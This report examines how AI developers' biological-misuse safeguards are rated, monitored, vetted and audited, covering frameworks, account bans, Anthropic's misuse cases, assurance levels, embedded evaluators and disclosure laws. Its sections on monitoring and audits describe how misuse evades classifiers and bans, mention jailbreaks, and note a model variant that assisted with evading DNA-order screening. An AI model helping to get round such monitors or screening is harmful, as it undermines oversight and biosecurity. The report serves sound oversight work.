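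xAI provides a case of both kinds, though the altered part concerns hacking. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, report that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI could reply that a draft isn't a promise, but a reader who saw only the final version would never have learned that the model had passed a line the company once proposed.

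Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

### How far documents match practice

Both groups of raters acknowledge their main weakness. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments but ignores them, and underrate one that does good work but writes little down. They check whether a framework describes a process, but can't tell whether the process is well designed. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having one.

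The ratings can fail to predict which models refuse dangerous biology questions most often in other groups' tests. xAI scored 5% for risk treatment, against 38% for OpenAI and 27% for Google DeepMind. Yet in May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused more of BioTIER's high-risk prompts than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI's low rating looks more deserved on resistance to attack, since FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 very cheap to jailbreak. The study's frameworks also predate these models.

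OpenAI, by contrast, had one of the best-rated frameworks, yet a pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, by itself, refused almost no requests for help evading DNA-order screening. Reading the framework would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the model.

Stelling et al. and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their agreement mostly shows that different people read the same documents in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. For another domain, it used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. If a company's published documents overstated its biological filters, every rater who relied on them would repeat the mistake.

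Raters can score the same company's safety framework very differently. The Index gave Anthropic's a B−, while SaferAI's researchers gave it 34%. Anthropic rewrote the framework between the two assessments, which may explain part of the gap. The scales also differ, because SaferAI compares companies with nuclear power stations and airlines.

Disagreement between raters can be more informative. Meta scored a point above Google DeepMind in the framework study, but AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the Index also put Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments, while the other ratings also count research and system cards. A reader could reasonably prefer either company, depending on whether they care about commitments or published evidence.

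The Future of Life Institute's campaigning also affects what its Index measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a statement the Institute lists among its own projects. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Neither is evidence about a biological safeguard, though the outside experts decide how much each counts.

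### Whether grading disclosure does any good

The raters respond to the complaint that they grade paperwork by arguing that the paperwork matters in itself. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think companies should document publicly. If a company has excellent safeguards but won't describe them, nobody outside can hold it to them, and a low score is a fair reflection of that. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but they regard that exposure as part of what makes the promise valuable.

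This is a good defence of the ratings as measures of accountability, but it is weaker for biology than for most subjects, because a company sometimes has a sound reason to keep safeguard details private. The rule that lets outside verification replace a public description partly addresses this, since a company could show an assessor what it can't safely publish.

The raters also argue that public grades change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute openly aims to create "reputational pressure". Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They add that one company's commitment makes it harder for others to claim that the same commitment is impractical. But they warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

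The best direct evidence concerns disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, December 2025) reported that five companies had taken part in the Institute's survey for the first time, and called this a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, including Meta, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

There is less sign that grades improve safety practices. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, only Meta received a higher overall grade, and four received lower ones. The panel and indicators changed slightly between editions, so small changes in grades may mean little. But the experts also found that the four highest-graded companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges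 even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The companies might have retreated further if nobody had been grading them, but there is no way to tell.

Some companies published fuller frameworks during the same period. The Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching at the time, so the laws may have influenced the companies more than the grades did.

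## Monitoring, account bans and vetted access

Developers can't rely on refusals and filters alone against an attacker who needs a long series of answers, so they also monitor accounts, ban some users and vet others for fuller access. They can also report a user to the authorities.

Outsiders see almost nothing of how developers monitor and ban accounts. Users generally don't learn that a conversation has been flagged. Testers usually work with bans switched off, as UK AISI did in 2025, because a ban would end the test. A red team can therefore test a product for months without finding out whether the company would have caught the team.

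Some customers' contracts also limit monitoring. Under "zero data retention", a developer agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts and answers. Filters can still act while the model is writing, but investigators can't search past conversations for patterns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It has made exceptions for some other models. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5.1 until a new system was ready. That system will run automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own infrastructure. An auditor who wanted to read a flagged conversation might then need the customer's permission as well as Anthropic's.

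### Who gets fuller access

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its model family for the life sciences, in April 2026 as a preview for American enterprise customers, The Decoder reported. It opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In August, Anthropic was enrolling the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government, and by late November life scientists could apply.

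OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to the specialised models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms of a separate programme for its mainline models.

| Programme | What approved users get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models for biological work | Verifiable identity and affiliation; a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission |
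| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Discovery | An older Rosalind model for everyday research | Verification of the organisation; stricter monitoring than in the Research tier |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Research | The most capable Rosalind models | Additional review, even for organisations that already have Discovery |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetting of the organisation; 30 days of data retention by default |

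The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind monitors accounts and vets users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. The article doesn't describe who qualifies or what access they get, and outsiders would need to know these rules to check the programme.

OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, even though Research users get the stronger models. It presumably relies on the additional review to compensate, so a mistake in that review would matter more. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the company offers more widely with stronger safeguards. Those safeguards, and Anthropic's decision about who may do without them, keep unapproved users from the full biological capabilities.

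Much of the vetting depends on what applicants report about themselves. Under OpenAI's terms for the mainline programme, applicants tick boxes to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can demand more documents and suspend access at its sole discretion, but the terms don't provide for an outside audit of customers' controls or of OpenAI's decisions.

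Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI developers can "piggyback" on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous material. This is sensible where the protocols are good, but the safeguard then depends partly on the customer, so an outsider would have to check the customer too.

### A hypothetical 100 million conversations

Malicious users are probably very rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to run and judge. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations, ten of them malicious, and its monitor flags 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

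- True flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False flags: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 10,500 is real. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 8,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for four to five people. The reviewers would have to recognise nine or ten real cases among 100,000 false ones. If the monitor's errors are independent, there is also a 40% chance that it missed at least one of the ten real cases.

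A second automated check can remove most of the false alarms. If it kept 95% of the true flags and discarded 99% of the false ones, reviewers would get about nine real cases and 1,000 false alarms. But this works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and each additional check can discard a real case.

| Number in the example | Could an outsider learn it? |
|---|---|
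| 100 million conversations | Yes, if the developer published the total or let an auditor count |
| About 100,000 flags | Yes, in the same way |
| 0.1% false-alarm rate | Yes, very nearly. Almost every conversation is harmless, so the rate is close to flags divided by conversations |
| 95% detection rate | Only as an estimate, from planted conversations |
| 10 malicious conversations | No, and the developer doesn't know either |

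An auditor could not get the missing numbers by reading a sample of unflagged conversations. If the monitor had missed all ten malicious conversations, an auditor who read 10,000 unflagged ones would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding any of them, so the sample would almost always look the same as if the monitor had caught all ten.

Developers have published a few such figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure covers every subject, not just biology, and counts interventions rather than account reviews. It implies that the safeguards interrupted harmless work in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it doesn't measure how much misuse got past them.

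A count of banned accounts is even less informative, because it doesn't show how many people were using them. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese firm Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, then switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. In one of the biological cases, a single account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or one operator opening many accounts.

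### Anthropic's September 2026 cases

Anthropic published that report on 10 September and believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The five cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The bans did not stop the research, and Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of it.

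In the second case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says its filters limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, whose help was mostly clerical. In the third, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it, and Anthropic cites the project's explicit focus on weakening the virus as a reason.

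The last two cases concerned toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned these accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country wouldn't have broken those rules.

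Several of these details reflect badly on Anthropic, which makes the account more believable. But the company stood to benefit from its conclusion that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because it was about to open one.

Outsiders can inspect very little of the biological case. That section contains no transcripts or account records, and Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The same report's sections on hacking and fraud are easier to check because they list web domains, network addresses and malware that other security teams can look for, and Microsoft had already described one of the hacking methods in July. A biological case leaves fewer such traces, but Anthropic could have shown redacted conversations to an independent specialist and published the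 specialist's opinion.

No authority appears to have publicly confirmed any of the five cases. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and the AI companies affected, but doesn't name them. A government that knew the institution could perhaps establish whether the grant application existed. The purpose of the research would be harder to establish because, as Anthropic warns, even the researchers may not know a programme's ultimate purpose.

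News coverage added no independent evidence and introduced some errors. Anthropic had reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* misapplied a remark about the limits of laboratory-style model evaluations to the five cases. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries Reuters reporting, noted that the disclosure "met some skepticism". Sceptics and supporters have no evidence to examine, so their judgments rest largely on how far they trust Anthropic.

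### Tests that could work

The operator's quick return showed that Anthropic's bans had not kept the operator out. Planned tests could measure more than this incident revealed. Neither OpenAI's terms for vetted users nor Anthropic's account of its five cases mentions a test of the kinds described here.

A developer could allow an outside body to open accounts that its monitoring team doesn't know about. A few senior staff would have to know about the test, so that nobody reported the testers to the police. Biologists would write conversations that resembled misuse without producing anything dangerous. The testers would then record whether the system flagged them, how long that took, what the reviewer did and whether they could regain access after a ban. This would test the whole process from detection to enforcement, which red-teaming with bans switched off does not do.

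Such a test would give only a rough detection rate. If the system flagged 19 of 20 test accounts, the estimate would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. The result would also apply only to people who behave like the testers. Testers can imitate a clumsy impostor more easily than a virologist with a real grant, and Anthropic's cases suggest that the virologist is harder for a monitor to judge.

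Auditors could also examine a sample of flags, but in the hypothetical above, a random 1,000 of the 100,000 flags would contain no real case about 91% of the time. They would learn more by sampling accounts that had reached a human reviewer, including those the reviewer cleared, and having a second specialist judge them without seeing the first decision. Auditors could then check whether the company had followed its own rules on banning users and telling the authorities. That matters because OpenAI reportedly suspended users who had obtained dangerous answers from GPT-5 but did not notify any authority. The auditors would need access to the logs, probably on the developer's premises.

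To check vetted access, testers could submit applications from invented organisations and count the approvals. They would need the developer's permission, since OpenAI's terms, for example, treat false information as a material breach of contract. If OpenAI rejected all 30 of 30 invented applicants, the true approval rate for applicants like them could still be as high as about 10%. Genuine laboratories should also apply, to check that the programme doesn't turn them away too.

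Invented applicants would test whether a developer can spot an impostor, but not whether it can spot a real scientist who passes every check of identity and affiliation but wants the model for a purpose other than the one stated. Testers would have to check for that after approval. With the agreement of a customer's management, an employee could stage a suspicious project, and the testers could see whether the developer noticed, whether the customer's named overseer noticed, and whether a report reached OpenAI within the required 24 hours.

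## Audits, on-site evaluators and disclosure laws

Planted accounts and invented applicants would reveal more if the testers could also read the developer's logs and question its reviewers. An audit provides that access. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information.

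A model tester sends requests and scores the answers. An auditor can also read records, interview staff and examine the systems that customers use, then judge the findings against a stated standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. SecureBio's tests showed that, on its own, one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused one kind of dangerous request. An auditor could then have asked why earlier checkpoints had refused, whether OpenAI's own tests had caught the change, and who at the company could have stopped the launch.

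This wider view guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. A developer might have excellent filters on its chat product and weaker ones on a version for selected customers. A model that refuses to write a whole dangerous procedure might still supply it piece by piece in separate conversations. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the public product's filters.

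### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor has more access, spends more time and relies less on the company's word. The biological findings in this table are invented equivalents of the paper's sample conclusions, which concern subjects such as hacking and computing power.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What an auditor might say about a biological safeguard | What could still be wrong |
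|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | "In three weeks, we found no universal biological jailbreak in the launch version." | The company's account of the product; weaker safeguards on other products |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, incident records and release decisions; staff from several departments | "We reran a sample of the company's jailbreak tests, got similar results and confirmed that customers receive the version we tested." | Faults in systems the auditor didn't sample; deliberate concealment |
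| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant records and staff, with continuous monitoring | "The filters on every product have met the agreed standard since March." | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and surprise visits by several independent teams | "No unfiltered version has run outside the approved programme, even allowing for attempts to deceive us." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

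An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs are rough estimates. When the paper came out in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 with some investment, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

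Some known faults show what each level would add. An AAL-1 auditor can switch off the filters, so they could have found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. An AAL-2 auditor would see information on past incidents, which might include the dangerous answers that OpenAI employees reportedly kept finding after GPT-5's release. An AAL-3 auditor's continuous monitoring should catch the later fall in GPT-5.5's refusal rate, which an AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed.

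An AAL-4 audit could establish which filters ran, on which products and with what results. Even then, judging how much a model helps someone make a weapon would require evidence from biology, such as laboratory trials, which greater access to the company's records can't replace.

### How evaluators could work inside a developer

Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer, could provide much of this access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by GovAI, sets out how this could work. The 2026 pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI covered the companies' internal AI agents, not biology. The paper also focuses mainly on internal AI, but most of its advice on access, timing and reporting would suit biological safeguards.

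Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. They say the developer should grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal. Evaluators would test systems directly, interview staff and read internal documents, so they could check each source against the others.

An evaluator checking a biological safeguard could follow a flagged conversation from the filter to the human reviewer to the decision about the account, then ask the reviewer whether cases are usually handled that way. They could also count the flags that automated checks discard before any person sees them. If those checks discard real cases, neither the written procedure nor a test of the filter would reveal it.

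How long evaluators stay affects what they can find. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic for the first pilot. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. A fixed period is easier to plan, but it may end before the evaluators understand the systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, as at American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors from the regulator. The case for this is strong in biology, because some models' refusal rates have changed by more than ten percentage points within weeks.

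Where evaluators can't be on site continuously, the paper recommends regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. For biology, a major change might be a looser filter or a new access programme for vetted users. Evaluators could also arrive unannounced, which would give the company less chance to prepare a favourable picture. It would also leave less time to arrange security, and the company might not agree to unannounced visits.

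Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. That statement would matter a great deal in biology, where the best evidence of a serious fault may be an answer too dangerous to publish. The terms of the OpenAI investigation gave the company much more freedom to redact, allowing it to withhold any non-public information except an agreed description of the work.

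Evaluators would also need a way to escalate serious concerns that the company did not act on. The paper proposes making a named senior employee accountable for the company's response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to a government. METR's public report on the first pilot describes no such formal procedure.

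Reporting to a government would be especially useful in biology because UK AISI and CAISI can call on people cleared to see hazardous results. Charnock and colleagues accept that such reporting might make companies less willing to give evaluators access while the arrangement is voluntary.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have started

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access at his company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments.

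UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

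SecureBio, the evaluator with the most relevant biological expertise, appears to have much weaker terms. Anthropic names it as one of its evaluators, but UA.News places it in the lowest of three tiers. If that account is right, SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

That would also be hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that it publishes a report alongside the developer's. Anthropic has a good reason to check a biological report for hazardous details before it comes out, but a right to redact those details would serve that purpose without letting Anthropic block the whole report.

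On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. This first phase concentrates on alignment and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and none of the four specialises in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. By the end of November, neither company appeared to have begun an embedded assessment of its biological safeguards.

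### What developers must show, and to whom

Embedded assessments depend on companies' promises, but several laws now require developers to disclose some of the same information. Depending on the law, this information goes to the public, a regulator or a private auditor.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must show, and to whom | From when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Model evaluations, including independent ones, to the European Commission's AI Office | Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk |
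| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and release reports to the public; summaries of risk from internal use to the state | January 2026 | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks to the public; serious incidents to the state | January 2027 | Frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks to the public; evidence of compliance to an independent auditor every year | Audits from 2028 | Frameworks |
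| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Evidence that controls work to an outside auditor or evaluator, and the results to a board committee | Signed September 2026; voluntary | No commitment to publish the results |

The EU Code has the most direct requirement for outside testing. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Exceptions apply if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people are qualified.

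Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties in the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The consortium that includes SecureBio is due to supply the Commission with biological tests, which should let it examine a model without relying entirely on the developer's choice of evaluator.

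California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A developer could meet this reporting requirement by stating that no outsiders took part. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

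SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knew its biological filters were failing could face legal action for claiming in a system card that they worked. But the state would first have to learn of the failure, and employees are more likely than outsiders to know about it.

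New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar disclosure duties from 1 January 2027, requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU Code fully covers intentional misuse, which includes biological weapons, while the California and New York laws cover it only partly.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the section of the law that requires a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. These provisions don't require the auditor to test the safeguards by attacking them.

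The Accord of 29 September carries no legal penalties, and Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

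The Accord's internal controls must cover biosecurity, among other areas. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside evaluator is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and according to the text, it "may make sense" to put the commitments into law later.

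None of these rules guarantees that the public will see the results of an outsider's attack on a biological filter. The EU Code comes closest to requiring such an attack, but the detailed results go to the Commission.

### Following the rules and stopping an attacker

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what a law or its own framework required, which is different from testing whether the safeguard stops people from getting dangerous help. The same product can pass either assessment and fail the other.

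| A compliance auditor asks | A test of effectiveness asks |
|---|---|
| Did the company attack its filters before launch, as it promised? | Can a skilled attacker get past the filters? |
| Did the responsible executive approve the release? | Was the evidence for approval right? |
| Did staff review flagged accounts within the company's deadline? | Does the monitoring catch a realistic impostor? |
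| Did the company consider using an outside evaluator? | What did the outside evaluator find? |

A company with weak safeguards can pass a compliance audit if its own framework requires little. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say in their frameworks that they use outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible". An auditor might find that a company had kept this promise even though no outsider had tested its biological filters. SaferAI's ratings showed that few frameworks contain more measurable commitments.

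The company can also reword the standard, so an auditor should compare the framework with earlier versions and report any change that would have altered the verdict.

The Accord's wording covers more than compliance but less than effectiveness. A filter that lets through requests it should block isn't operating as intended, so the evaluator would have to test it. But the company decides what it intends the filter to do. Anthropic says it designed one of its biological classifiers to stop novices, so that classifier could operate as intended and still let a specialist's dangerous work through.

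Compliance audits can still reveal that a company skipped a test, ignored a warning or launched a different version from the one it had assessed. An outside attacker could not establish any of this by sending prompts. Audits also need fewer biologists, since an auditor can check dates, signatures and version numbers without understanding virology. But the public may take a clean report as proof that the product is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less.

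An auditor could reduce this confusion by giving separate verdicts instead of a single overall grade, which would hide a result like the one in this invented example: "The company completed every test in its framework. But our specialists found one universal biological jailbreak, which still worked on the launch version."

### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry that on-site evaluators will learn valuable secrets, including some outside the scope of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Similar limits exist in American patent cases, where experts may review an opponent's source code on secured computers but take no copies. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk in some respects than employees, who may be able to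 move directly to a rival.

Working on site can also improve security. Remote evaluators need credentials to reach a model over the internet, and an attacker could steal them. On-site evaluators can use machines the company controls. But security restrictions shouldn't give the company control over the evaluators' notes and records, because that could undermine their independence.

Evaluators also have private test questions to protect. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used software from the nonprofit OpenMined and secure hardware to protect both sides' information. So far this approach has involved only small systems that weren't in public use.

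If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. This would discourage secrecy without forcing the company to disclose everything. In biology, the auditor might need a government specialist's opinion to decide whether the reason was good.

Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might do the same with an AI evaluator's findings. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that allow them take on this risk, which puts them at a disadvantage to their rivals. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that the assessment took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but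 it would let them suppress the results that the public most needs. A legal duty on every developer to allow assessments would address the disadvantage more directly.

### Finding enough biologists

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell offers no measurements, and six people can certainly find important faults, but his objection is fair against any claim that the team has examined the whole company.

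The shortage is probably worse in biology. Placing two resident biologists at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take twelve people, nearly as many as the fifteen specialists who wrote BioTIER's questions. Many people with suitable experience already work for a developer, a government institute or SecureBio.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for specialist subjects. Generalists could then check the logs, versions and approvals, and biologists would only need to judge threats, harmful requests and dangerous answers. Charnock and colleagues add that standard contracts would save time and that growing demand could expand the supply of evaluators. More money can attract people to the work, but training a virologist takes years. For now, regular visits by a shared team of specialists may be more realistic than a resident biologist at every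 company.

### Who pays the auditor

The collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed how badly financial audits can fail, and Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. So few companies develop frontier AI that a specialist auditor could easily end up in this position.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture has prompted concern about evaluators' financial independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule alone wouldn't exclude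 a business partner with a large contract to protect.

Nonprofit evaluators can avoid the problem if someone else funds them, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which evaluators would use their own money. The amount of scrutiny would then depend on donors. Other proposals would make auditors disclose their financial ties, limit how much of their income comes from one client, and impose a waiting period before they can work for a company they have audited. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.
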